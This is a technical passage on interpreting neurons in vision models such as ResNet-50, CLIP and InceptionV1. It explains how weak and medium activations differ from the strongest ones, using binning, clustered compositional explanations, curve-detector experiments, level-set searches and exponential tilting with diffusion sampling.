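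| Sample | Activations | Images available | Share showing snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, each of the lowest three bins | 0 to 3 | about 16,770 per bin | 0.6% |
| Equal width, each of the upper seven bins | 3 to 10 | 100 per bin | 100% |
| Quantile, each of the lowest nine bins | 0 to 2.74 | 5,100 per bin | 0.6% |
| Quantile, top bin | 2.74 to 10 | 5,100 | 14% |
| Top 20 images | 9.8 to 10 | 20 | 100% |

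With equal-width bins, the change from dogs to snow at an activation of 3 is obvious. With quantile bins, even the top tenth consists mostly of dogs, so a researcher could mistake the few snow images for noise.

Equal-width bins have the opposite weakness if the researcher doesn't weight them. With 50 images from each bin, about 351 of the 500 labelled images show snow, which suggests that snow causes 70% of the unit's responses. Weighting the bins by their true sizes gives the correct figure of 2%. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, the same as for 500 images drawn at random from all images that activate the unit. But a random draw would include only about seven images with activations above 3.

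A compromise is to use quantile bins that become narrower towards the top. For some neurons, Oikarinen and Weng show images from the top 0.01%, then from the top 0.01% to 0.1%, and so on to the top 10%. In one neuron, the top band covers activations from 6.37 to 7.84 and the lowest covers 1.13 to 2.88. For the two-cue unit, such bands would contain 100% snow at the top, then 67%, then 0.6%, so they would reveal both roles. The lowest band would include many images that do not activate the unit, which is a reason to calculate the quantiles from positive activations only.

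### Two neurons in ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of neuron 136, in the last block of layers of ResNet-50, into eight equal-width bins between zero and the maximum. For each bin, they plotted the share of images belonging to each ImageNet class or group of classes. The plot shows the images shifting from dog-like animals to snow and skiing as the activation rises.

They did the same for neuron 140, the bird neuron. The dominant type of bird changes with the level of activation, so a visualisation of the maximum may show the right kind of animal but the wrong species for most of the images that activate the neuron. "Bird" is a good description of the weak activations, unlike a more precise description taken from the top examples.

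Using existing class labels makes blinding unnecessary, because nobody judges the images after seeing their activations. However, the labels identify only what the classes name. A husky photographed in snow counts as a dog even if the snow, not the dog, activates neuron 136. Finding out how often this happens would require looking at where in the image the neuron is active. The upper bins also hold far fewer images than the lower ones, so their percentages are less certain.

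### Three neurons in CLIP

Goh and colleagues labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to study three neurons in CLIP. One of these neurons responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations (measured from zero) were related to him. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Another neuron responds most strongly to words and images related to mental illness. It responds more weakly to sad or stressed faces, drugs and the names of negative emotions.

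The researchers call the third neuron the East Africa neuron, although the word "Ghana" activates it most strongly. They labelled more than 400 images for it. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations, but medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but visible in almost any picture of people, while flags are stronger evidence but rare. They say this was the first neuron they had studied closely that responded to distinctly different things at medium and strong activations.

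In all three neurons, the inputs that cause weak activations are related to those that cause strong ones, but aren't fainter versions of them. For example, the neuron that responds strongly to photographs of Trump responds more weakly to photographs of Pence. Someone who knows American politics might guess from the top examples that the neuron also responds to Trump's associates, but would have trouble guessing which ones and how strongly. The three neurons are a small, deliberate selection, so they don't show how common such relationships are.

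Binned labels measure *specificity*, or how often a concept is present when the unit is active at a given level. They give little information about *sensitivity*, or how often the unit is active when the concept is present. Suppose that 2,000 of the 949,000 images that leave the two-cue unit silent contained snow. The unit would then miss two thirds of all snow images, yet nine out of ten random samples of 50 of these images would contain no snow.

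To measure sensitivity, we have to start from the concept. Goh and colleagues searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and recorded how strongly each person's photographs activated the Trump neuron. They note that images collected this way may not represent the category.

### Clustered Compositional Explanations

Labelling by hand is practical for a few neurons, but not for a whole layer. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, automated the labelling using images in which people had already marked the objects, parts, colours and scenes.

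Network Dissection, a 2017 method, assigns each unit one concept. It sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then chooses the concept whose labelled areas overlap best with the areas above the threshold. The other 99.5% of activations affect the choice only by marking areas the concept should avoid. If a unit is active at 5% of positions, the top 0.5% is a tenth of its positive activations. A 2020 extension, Compositional Explanations, replaced the single concept with a logical formula but kept the threshold.

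Clustered Compositional Explanations produces a formula for each of several activation ranges:

1. Collect the unit's non-zero activations at all positions in all images.
2. Divide these values into five clusters with K-means, an algorithm that places five centres so that the values lie close to their nearest centre. The lowest and highest values in each cluster mark the ends of an activation range.
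3. For one range, mark the areas of each image where the activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the formula of three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, whose areas best match the marked ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other ranges.

The measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that both the formula and the activations cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the activations cover 100 positions, the formula covers 150, and they share 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25.

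Testing every candidate formula would take too long, so the search first calculates an upper limit on each formula's IoU and skips those that cannot have the highest IoU. In a test on the usual top 0.5% range, this reduced the average number of formulas to score from 39,656 to 129 per unit and cut the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred clusters to quantile bins because quantile edges can split the activations for one concept between several bins, which lowers the concept's overlap in each. Clusters don't always separate concepts cleanly either. The best division of the two-cue unit's image-level activations into five clusters has its highest edge at about 5.1. The top cluster would contain only snow, but the cluster below it would mix snow with about 40 times as many dogs.

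The main experiments used the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. Many formulas for low activations were combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues then ran the method on untrained networks and found that every cluster got formulas of this kind. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are random. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) calls activations "unspecialised" if the whole formula is a default label.

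The table gives the share of unspecialised clusters among 128 randomly chosen units in each of two networks, along with two measures of fit for ResNet18.

| Cluster | Unspecialised, ResNet18 (with ReLU) | Unspecialised, DenseNet161 (layer without ReLU) | Mean IoU, ResNet18 | Share of activations the formula covers, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 0.15 | 49% |
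| 3 | 1% | 95% | 0.12 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% | 0.09 | 22% |

In DenseNet161, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle cluster. Most unspecialised activations also appear in that cluster. Default labels are therefore associated with values near zero rather than with the lowest values.

The IoU column shows that automatic scores can mislead. The lowest cluster in ResNet18 has the highest IoU even though almost all its formulas are meaningless, probably because both its activations and the colours cover large parts of the images. Without the untrained networks for comparison, these formulas would look like the best explanations.

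Above the lowest clusters, La Rosa and colleagues often saw what they call *progressive specialisation*. Lower activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The lower activations also tend to surround the object that causes the higher ones. Progressive specialisation partly supports reading weak activations as weaker versions of x*, although the content becomes less specific rather than fainter.

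Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges, as neuron 368 does with windmills, closets and amusement parks. When the researchers inspected the 128 units by hand, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with 31% in an earlier study of the highest activations. In the remaining 15% or so, the concepts were related at every level. The researchers caution that these judgements are subjective. A unit also has more chances to receive an unrelated label with five formulas than with one.

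### Are labels for low activations ambiguous?

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object to dividing the range in this way because low activations "may lead to ambiguous interpretations". They did not test this claim on low activations. Their method takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly and derives candidate concepts from them. It then generates new images of each concept and measures what percentage activate the neuron above the threshold for its top 1% of activations. In ResNet-50, the average was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this advantage comes from discarding concepts that score below average before calculating the final figure.

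This kind of verification is useful for checking a description of strong activations, but it would miss the dogs in the two-cue unit, because nobody would propose dogs after seeing the top 20 images. Even if somebody did, only about 18% of images like the dataset's dog images would exceed the threshold of 2.45, compared with 76% of the snow images, so dogs would look like a wrong answer even though they account for most of the unit's activations.

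The ResNet18 results largely support the objection for values near zero, since 93% of the lowest clusters received default labels. But a default label doesn't prove that the activations are random, because a neuron that responded to something missing from the list of concepts could also receive one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the fixed list but still labels activations by cluster. La Rosa and colleagues also found that masking the lowest cluster changes some of the network's predictions, so these activations have effects even when no label fits them.

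The objection is much weaker for the middle of the range. Almost none of the third and fourth clusters in ResNet18 were unspecialised, and their formulas covered more of the activations than the highest cluster's formulas did, although this comparison somewhat favours the lower clusters because larger areas overlap more easily by chance. La Rosa and colleagues also removed everything from the images except the areas that matched the formula, and compared the unit's activations before and after. The similarity was 0.62 for the third cluster and 0.58 for the highest, so by this measure too, formulas for medium activations are about as good as those for strong ones.

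Work on language models has found a similar mixture. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the distributions of a neuron's activations for different concepts. In most polysemantic neurons, the distributions had distinct averages and overlapped little. In others, they overlapped completely, so no choice of bins could separate the concepts. The overlap was greatest in the neurons that mattered least for the concepts.

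*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a learned feature's highest activations commonly have a clear focus, while its lower ones are noisier. One feature responded most strongly to text about nuclear weapons and more weakly to text about international conflict in general, a broader pattern that a reader can still describe. Another responded most strongly to text about the Space Shuttle, and its lower activations included some text about spacecraft and some unrelated text.

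Weakly activating inputs can also help label a neuron when they have no label of their own. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a method that shows a labelling model a neuron's top images alongside similar images that activate it only weakly. The comparison discourages labels for things the two groups have in common.

### How the dataset changes the labels

All these methods describe a unit's behaviour on a particular dataset, and the description can change a lot with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 using BERT, a language model from 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers in its final representation of a sentence as a neuron. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described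 characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The top ten activations from any two datasets covered overlapping ranges only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. The strongest examples in one dataset can therefore be medium ones in another. Bins defined as a percentage of the maximum would also shift between datasets, so a comparison should use the same activation values as bin edges for each dataset.

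The researchers attribute the misleading patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. Sentences at one edge of a dataset may therefore share a topic, even if the topic does not become steadily more common towards that edge. This could also make strong activations look more coherent than weak ones. Sentences with the same small activation can come from many different parts of the dataset, in which case a random sample of them will look unrelated.

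To look beyond the top examples, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five quantile bins and counted how often each of 915 common words and word pieces occurred in each bin. If a word's frequency rises or falls steadily across all five bins, the neuron has a consistent relationship with that word over its whole range. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of combinations of neuron and word. It happened for between 23% and 30% in each dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, so most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all of them. Some did, since 1.9% is still about four times what we would expect if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated.

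Vision results also depend on the data, though to varying degrees. When La Rosa and colleagues replaced their concept dataset with another, Pascal, the mean IoU for the five clusters hardly changed, but the labels still depended on which concepts the dataset contained. In 2026, Ji and colleagues found that their verification method worked less well for a network trained on satellite images, with an average activation rate of 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. This was partly because the generated test images looked little like views from above.

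## A worked case: testing one curve-detecting unit over its whole range

Cammarata and colleagues' 2020 study of curve detectors is probably the most thorough test of whether a visualisation of what activates a unit most also shows what activates it weakly. The researchers studied ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, and did the most laborious experiments on one of them, 3b:379 (channel 379 of that layer). Feature visualisation of this neuron always produces a curve at a particular orientation, even when the optimisation objective includes a term that rewards diversity. The researchers took this as strong evidence that no other kind of image excites the neuron about as strongly. But they warned that its behaviour might be "completely different in the non-extreme activations", or that it might respond weakly both to messy curves and to something else.

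They divided the claim that the neuron detects curves into parts. *Causality* means the neuron responds to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany them. *Generality* means it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. *Purity* means it has no meaningful second function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) later cited these tests as a model for judging learned features in language models.

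Purity is the claim that depends most on weak activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concede that curve detectors might also respond to other stimuli that are rare or cause weaker activations. The exception for weaker activations is large, because almost all of the neuron's activations are weak.

### Random images at every level

The neuron's pre-activations span a wide range and average about −200. The 11% of cases in which the neuron is active lie at the upper end of this range. The researchers sampled images at random from different levels across the range, including negative ones.

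| Pre-activation | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves: too flat, off-orientation or otherwise defective |
| Near zero | Straight lines or images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Above zero, we would expect this pattern if weakly activating images were weaker versions of x*. Near zero, the images are more varied. Some are blank patches, which give the neuron nothing to respond to. Others contain both exciting and inhibiting curves that cancel out, as Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*.

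Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone might take it for a clock detector. But as with the picture of a bird on a branch, it is unclear what in these images causes the activation.

### Labelling images without seeing the activations

Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The researchers had drawn the same number from each bin of 100 activation units. He used four categories:

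- **Curve:** a curve with an orientation similar to that of the feature visualisation, crossing most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, slightly off-orientation or interrupted by an angle.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.

The categories separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the neuron were in neither of the first two. To find out why, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's pre-activation among the neurons in the previous layer. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's output multiplied by its weight. For example, for the unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the contributions to its pre-activation of 0.67 were about 0.07, −0.01 and 0.61.

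The researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the unit's response to an image, took the absolute values, and generated a picture that excites those neurons in the same proportions. These pictures revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. He had found faint curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. The researchers suggest that in these cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does.

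This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than that from the blind labels. When the researchers looked for faint curves, they already knew that the neuron had responded, and people often find patterns in unrelated inputs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with random sets of sentences. Taking absolute values also makes inhibiting features visible, so a curve in the picture may have inhibited the neuron rather than excited it. A stricter test would mix these pictures with ones made from images that leave the neuron inactive, and ask several people to label them blind.

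### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and photographs don't come with measurements of orientation or radius. The researchers therefore made their own stimuli, as neuroscientists do when they study the visual cortex.

They first rotated photographs that activate a curve detector and recorded the activations at each angle. A plot of activation against a property of the stimulus is called a *tuning curve*. Each neuron's tuning curve had a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's activation faded, another's began to rise.

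Drawings of curves with different orientations and radii gave finer control. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. The drawings that produced the strongest activations resembled the feature visualisation in both orientation and curvature. Filling or colouring the shapes made little difference, which supports the generality claim.

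Large changes in radius reduce the neuron's activation less than changes in orientation do. As a curve gets flatter, the range of orientations that activate the neuron becomes narrower, because a flatter curve contains fewer orientations. A straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, still partially activates the neuron within a narrow band of orientations.

The researchers then drew angles to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated the neuron when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and activated it most when both sides did. The highest activation rose each time the researchers rounded the corner further, so the neuron does prefer curves.

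The neuron responds more weakly to edges and angles than to x*, and each of these shapes matches part of the preferred curve. But an edge is a different shape rather than a fainter version of the curve, and someone who had seen only the visualisation might not expect a straight line to activate the neuron.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. A small activation therefore doesn't always mean the curve is a poor one, since a nearly identical curve may produce a much larger activation. The drawings varied in only these two ways, and the researchers expect changes to individual pixels to have even stronger effects.

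### Contribution to expected value

When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations became too rare to see on the plot. This weighting gives an activation of 1 the same importance as an activation of 1,000.

The researchers therefore used a measure that takes both frequency and size into account. The expected value of a unit's activation is its average over the dataset:

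E[f] = Σ a × P(f = a)

Each level a contributes a × P(f = a) to this sum. An activation of 10 that occurs once contributes as much as an activation of 1 that occurs ten times, and zeros contribute nothing. A level's contribution is a rough guide to its influence on later neurons, because each of them multiplies the activation by a weight and adds the result to its other inputs. It may undervalue strong activations, for instance because max pooling passes on only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

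In the two-cue unit's original mix, 1,000 images include 50 dog images with an average activation of 1.5 and one snow image with an average of 5. Snow accounts for 2% of the activating images but 5/(75 + 5), or about 6%, of the expected value.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the expected value. How much this reveals about weak activations depends on where in the range the expected value comes from. Given the exponential fall-off of the neuron's positive activations, with mean μ and a maximum of about 12μ, the shares are roughly as follows:

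| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Share of activating cases | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 63% | 26% |
| 8% to 25% | 32% | 54% |
| 25% to 50% | 5% | 18% |
| Above 50% | 0.2% | 2% |

On this estimate, activations above a quarter of the maximum contribute about 20% of the expected value. Even if curves or imperfect curves caused all of them, at least 35 of the 55 percentage points would have to come from smaller activations. The description "responds to curves" therefore applies well below the part of the range that x* represents.

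The curve explanation may still fail for the weakest activations. If every curve activated the neuron more strongly than every other image did, curves could account for 55% of the expected value while causing only the top 22% of activations, those above about 13% of the maximum. The other 78% of activating cases could then contain no curves. The blind labels suggest a more gradual decline in curves as activation falls, but the 55% figure alone doesn't rule out such a sharp split.

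### The other 45%

The remaining 45% of the expected value comes from images that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The researchers attribute this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves in the attribution pictures support the labelling-error explanation, but the researchers say only that there were "many" such images, so we can't calculate how much of the 45% they account for.

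Some of the 45% may be weak responses to edges and angles rather than error or noise. Cammarata defined "unrelated" images as those with no curve, which includes images of straight edges, and the experiments with drawn shapes show that some straight edges activate the neuron. The researchers describe weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. A fifth category for edges and angles would have shown how much of the 45% fits this description.

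The rest could still include a second function. Cammarata would probably have noticed a common one as he looked through hundreds of images, and the researchers conclude that any second function would have to be rare. Many unrelated weak causes would be harder to notice, because no theme would recur and they would look much like noise.

The results also don't establish how often the neuron misses curves. The weighted labels suggest that most images with curves activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors would dominate the recall, the share of curves that activate the neuron. Of a million cases, for example, about 890,000 leave the neuron inactive. Wrongly labelling 1% of these as curves would add 8,900 false curves. If activations are exponentially distributed, only about 740 cases exceed 5μ, so the false curves would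 outnumber them twelve to one.

### Weak responses in other curve detectors

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers. In the earlier layers, conv2d2 and 3a, each curve detector responds strongly to curves in one range of orientations and weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers call these weak responses *echoes*. A visualisation of the maximum would show only the preferred orientation. The opposite pattern activates the neuron instead of inhibiting it, as with the two-pixel unit whose exact negative gave a fifth of the maximum. The neurons in 3b have no echoes, so 3b:379 is from a layer with unusually clean curve detectors.

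Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. The researchers found from dataset images that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The responses at the other two angles helped them correct their description of the main one.

Early layers are also easier to understand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 80% of the neurons in early vision quite well, compared with about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 in the whole network. Success with 3b:379 is therefore weak evidence about later layers, where neurons respond to objects and are more often polysemantic.

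Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports learned features in the second layer of a vision transformer that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover all angles. The result extends the finding about orientation to a different architecture, but it doesn't show what in photographs activates those features weakly.

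### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Examining the weights is another way to look for a second function. At each point along the preferred curve, a 3b curve detector has positive weights for earlier curve detectors with similar orientations and negative weights for those with opposing orientations. This explains why partial matches produce small activations. Suppose five points on the curve each add 1 when the image matches there, and the bias is −1. A complete curve gives an activation of 4, while a straight edge that matches at two points gives 1.

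Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. These could matter a lot for weak activations, even though they matter little for strong ones. In the same example, fifty active inputs with weights of 0.04 would add 2. The bias would reduce this to 1, the same activation that the straight edge produces.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding by building a curve-detecting network from scratch. They set its weights according to the algorithm they had found, rather than copying them from InceptionV1. The network combines simple edge detectors into lines and early curves, then those into full curve detectors. It has around 50,000 parameters. Olah describes it as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights.

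When the researchers tested both networks on drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the algorithm explains how InceptionV1 responds to curves. It tells us less about the small activations that photographs cause, partly because the rebuilt network handles colours and textures less well than the original. If someone built a version that handled them equally well, they could run both networks on photographs and compare the small activations. Where 3b:379 responded and the rebuilt neuron did not, the unexplained weights would be the likely cause.

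### The missing curve detectors

The ten neurons in 3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network to look for features that might fill these gaps. Gorton judged each feature by random images from ten equal-width activation bins between zero and the feature's maximum.

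Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton also examined 3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Increasing the sparsity penalty lowered the maximum activation of the feature for both orientations and raised the maximum activations of the single-orientation features. This suggests that the feature for both orientations was partly a failure of the autoencoder.

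The close matches fit the claim that neurons such as 3b:379 are fairly pure, but Gorton did not measure how their small activations divide among the learned features. To save computing power, Gorton also sampled image positions more often where the layer was more active overall, so the autoencoders were trained on fewer positions with low activity. Gorton presents the work as a very early report, with examples that seem representative but no systematic test.

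Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, offer a different interpretation in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They trained a model whose features are blocks of directions that become active together, rather than separate directions. A single block covered curves at every orientation. They conclude that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are slices of one continuous representation of orientation.

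Within this block, a pattern that repeats once per full turn accounts for 59% of the variance, one that repeats twice for 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. The pattern that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and its opposite, so it could also explain the echoes in earlier layers. For example, if φ is the angle from a neuron's preferred orientation, cos φ + 1.5 cos 2φ is 2.5 at the preferred orientation and 0.5 at the opposite one.

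If this interpretation is right, a small activation of a single curve neuron is ambiguous. As a simple model, let r be the strength of the curve in the image and let

f = ReLU(r cos φ − 0.7)

With r = 1, the activation reaches zero at about 45 degrees, roughly as it does for 3b:379. A full-strength curve 40 degrees from the preferred orientation gives an activation of about 0.07, and so does a curve at the preferred orientation with 77% of the strength. Only the second curve is oriented like the visualisation of the maximum. The other neurons in the layer can help to distinguish the two. Ten neurons spread over 360 degrees are 36 degrees apart on average, so a curve that is 40 degrees off for one neuron will strongly activate a neighbour, unless it falls in one of the gaps in their coverage.

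## Generating and analysing inputs that activate a unit weakly

It is often unclear what in a photograph causes a weak activation, just as with a strong one. Optimised images can help, so an obvious idea is to search for an input that produces a small activation instead of the largest one.

### Searching for a chosen activation

To generate an input with activation t, we minimise

(f(x) − t)²

instead of maximising f(x). Each step of gradient descent raises the activation if it is below t and lowers it if it is above t. The search stops when the activation reaches t. Here f should again be the pre-activation.

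The result depends heavily on where the search starts. For example, suppose the unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and t = 0.5. A search from (1, 0) ends at (0.7, −0.4), and a search from (0, 1) ends at (−0.42, 0.44). Both results give 0.5, but they point in nearly opposite directions. Each search changes the input only along (3, 4), and only as far as necessary. If the input to such a unit were a photograph of a bus, the search would change it along a single direction, and the result would still look like a photograph. The starting image matters less in activation maximisation, because every step adds more of x* and the rescaling shrinks everything else.

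In deeper networks, inputs that produce the same activation can vary just as much. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, point out that a level set of a smooth function of d numbers has d − 1 dimensions wherever the gradient isn't zero. They wrote an algorithm that moves from one photograph towards another while removing the part of each step that would change the network's confidence. Starting from a goose, they produced an image that looks like a Scottish terrier but that a ResNet-50 still classified as a goose with very high confidence. This worked for every pair among five photographs from different classes. The experiment tested high confidence in a class rather than weak activation, but level sets at small activations have the same number of dimensions. A search for activation t could therefore end at an image that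 looks like almost anything.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, limited the search to images from a generator G, which turns a list z of 4,096 numbers into a fairly natural picture. They minimised

|f(G(z)) − t| + β D(G(z), x*)

where D measures how different two images look. A positive β keeps the result similar to x*, the image that maximises the activation, and a negative β makes it as different as possible. They ran 792,000 searches on 360 units of a ResNet-50, at eleven levels between zero and the maximum.

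In every layer Wang and Ponce tested, searches from random starting points found images farther from x* than those found by searches starting at x*, even at the same activation. They conclude that level sets generally consist of separate pieces around different peaks, assuming that a search can reach every part of the piece it starts in. Around a single peak in one of the last layers, the activation fell at a fairly similar rate in every direction, and the most distant image at a given level was on average 1.8 times as far from x* as the closest. Images from other pieces did not fit this pattern.

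At a fifth of the maximum, a researcher can find images that resemble x* or images that don't, depending on the starting point and the sign of β. Wang and Ponce suggest that a unit responding to several features can keep the same activation when one fades, as long as another remains. They also searched for images that activate neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. For one neuron, the images at 80% of the maximum showed the same round object in different hues, but most level sets had no such simple description.

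Researchers who model the brain have tied similar searches more closely to natural images. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes a method that alters a natural image to shift predicted brain activity in a chosen direction, while penalising changes in other directions. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes a search for images that produce arbitrary target activations in several brain regions at once, using a diffusion model (an image generator that gradually removes noise) to keep the images coherent. Both methods make the images look more natural, but a natural-looking image can still be unusual. To find out what normally activates a unit weakly, we also need a set of images that occur in realistic proportions.

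### Reweighting natural images

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou and colleagues propose explaining a unit with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. They draw samples from

q(x) = p(x) exp(b f(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. The number b, which is zero or positive, sets the pull towards high activations. At b = 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. As b grows, they concentrate on the images that activate the unit most.

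For each increase of 1 in activation, tilting multiplies an image's relative probability by e^b. Two images with the same activation keep their relative frequencies, whatever the value of b, so tilting changes how often each level of activation occurs but not the mix of images at that level.

Zhou and colleagues prove that q is the closest distribution to p among all those with a given average activation above the natural average. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q.

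A hard cut-off, such as showing only the top 1% of images, also raises the average activation. But it does so by discarding every image below the threshold. For a unit whose positive activations are exponentially distributed with mean μ, the two methods compare as follows (counting only images that activate the unit):

| Images | Average activation | Share with activations below μ | KL divergence from natural images |
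|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | μ | 63% | 0 |
| Tilted, with b = 1/(2μ) | 2μ | 39% | 0.31 |
| Cut off below μ | 2μ | 0% | 1 |

Both methods double the average, but only tilting keeps any of the weakest activations.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on points in a plane, grouped in four clusters. The "activation" of a point depended on its direction from the centre and ranged from 0 to 8, with an average of 4. They adjusted both methods to give averages of 5, 6 and 7, then measured how far the resulting distributions were from the original. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distances were 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51 respectively for tilting, and 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62 for the cut-off. Tilting was also more stable. Raising the target average by 0.08 changed the tilted distributions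 by at most 0.019 and those with a cut-off by up to 0.035.

### Tilting the two-cue unit

The unit that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs shows how to choose b. Its original mix has 1 snow image with an activation between 0 and 10, 50 dog images with activations between 0 and 3, and 949 images that leave it silent. After tilting, the average weight of a snow image is (e^(10b) − 1)/(10b), and that of a dog image is (e^(3b) − 1)/(3b). The silent images keep a weight of 1. At b = 0.5, a snow image has an average weight of 29.5 and a dog image 2.32, so snow's share of the active images is

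29.5 / (29.5 + 50 × 2.32) = 20%

| b | Snow's share of the images that activate the unit | Share of all images that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 87% | 73% |
| 2 | 99.99% | almost 100% |

At b = 0.5, most samples would be wasted on images that don't activate the unit. At b = 1, a set of 100 active images would include about 13 dogs, enough to reveal the second cue. At b = 2, only about one active image in 7,200 would show a dog, so the result would be no better than activation maximisation.

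Among images with activations below 3, snow accounts for 0.6% at every value of b, because tilting doesn't change the mix of images at a given activation level. None of the shares in the middle column describes these weak activations, so a researcher has to record each sample's activation and compare images at similar levels.

The same unit shows why cut-offs can be unstable. With a cut-off at 2.9, snow makes up 30% of the remaining images. Raising the cut-off to 3 increases this to 100%.

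Tilting can also aim at a particular level t. Replacing b f(x) with −c (f(x) − t)² gives

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−c (f(x) − t)²)

For a large c, this amounts to drawing natural images at random from those whose activations fall in a narrow bin around t. If we can sample this way, we therefore avoid the main weakness of minimising (f(x) − t)² alone.

### From tennis courts to tennis balls

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in its place. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

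1. Start from random noise.
2. Predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Remove a little noise, as the diffusion model normally would.
4. Move the noisy image slightly in the direction that increases the unit's activation on the predicted image. A larger b makes this move larger.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

The method works for any score that has a gradient, so it could also use the version that aims at a level t. But it only approximates q. Exact sampling would have to account for every finished image that a noisy image could still become, whereas EnergyDPS uses a single prediction. The proportions among the generated images may therefore differ from those in q, which matters if we want to know what usually causes weak activations.

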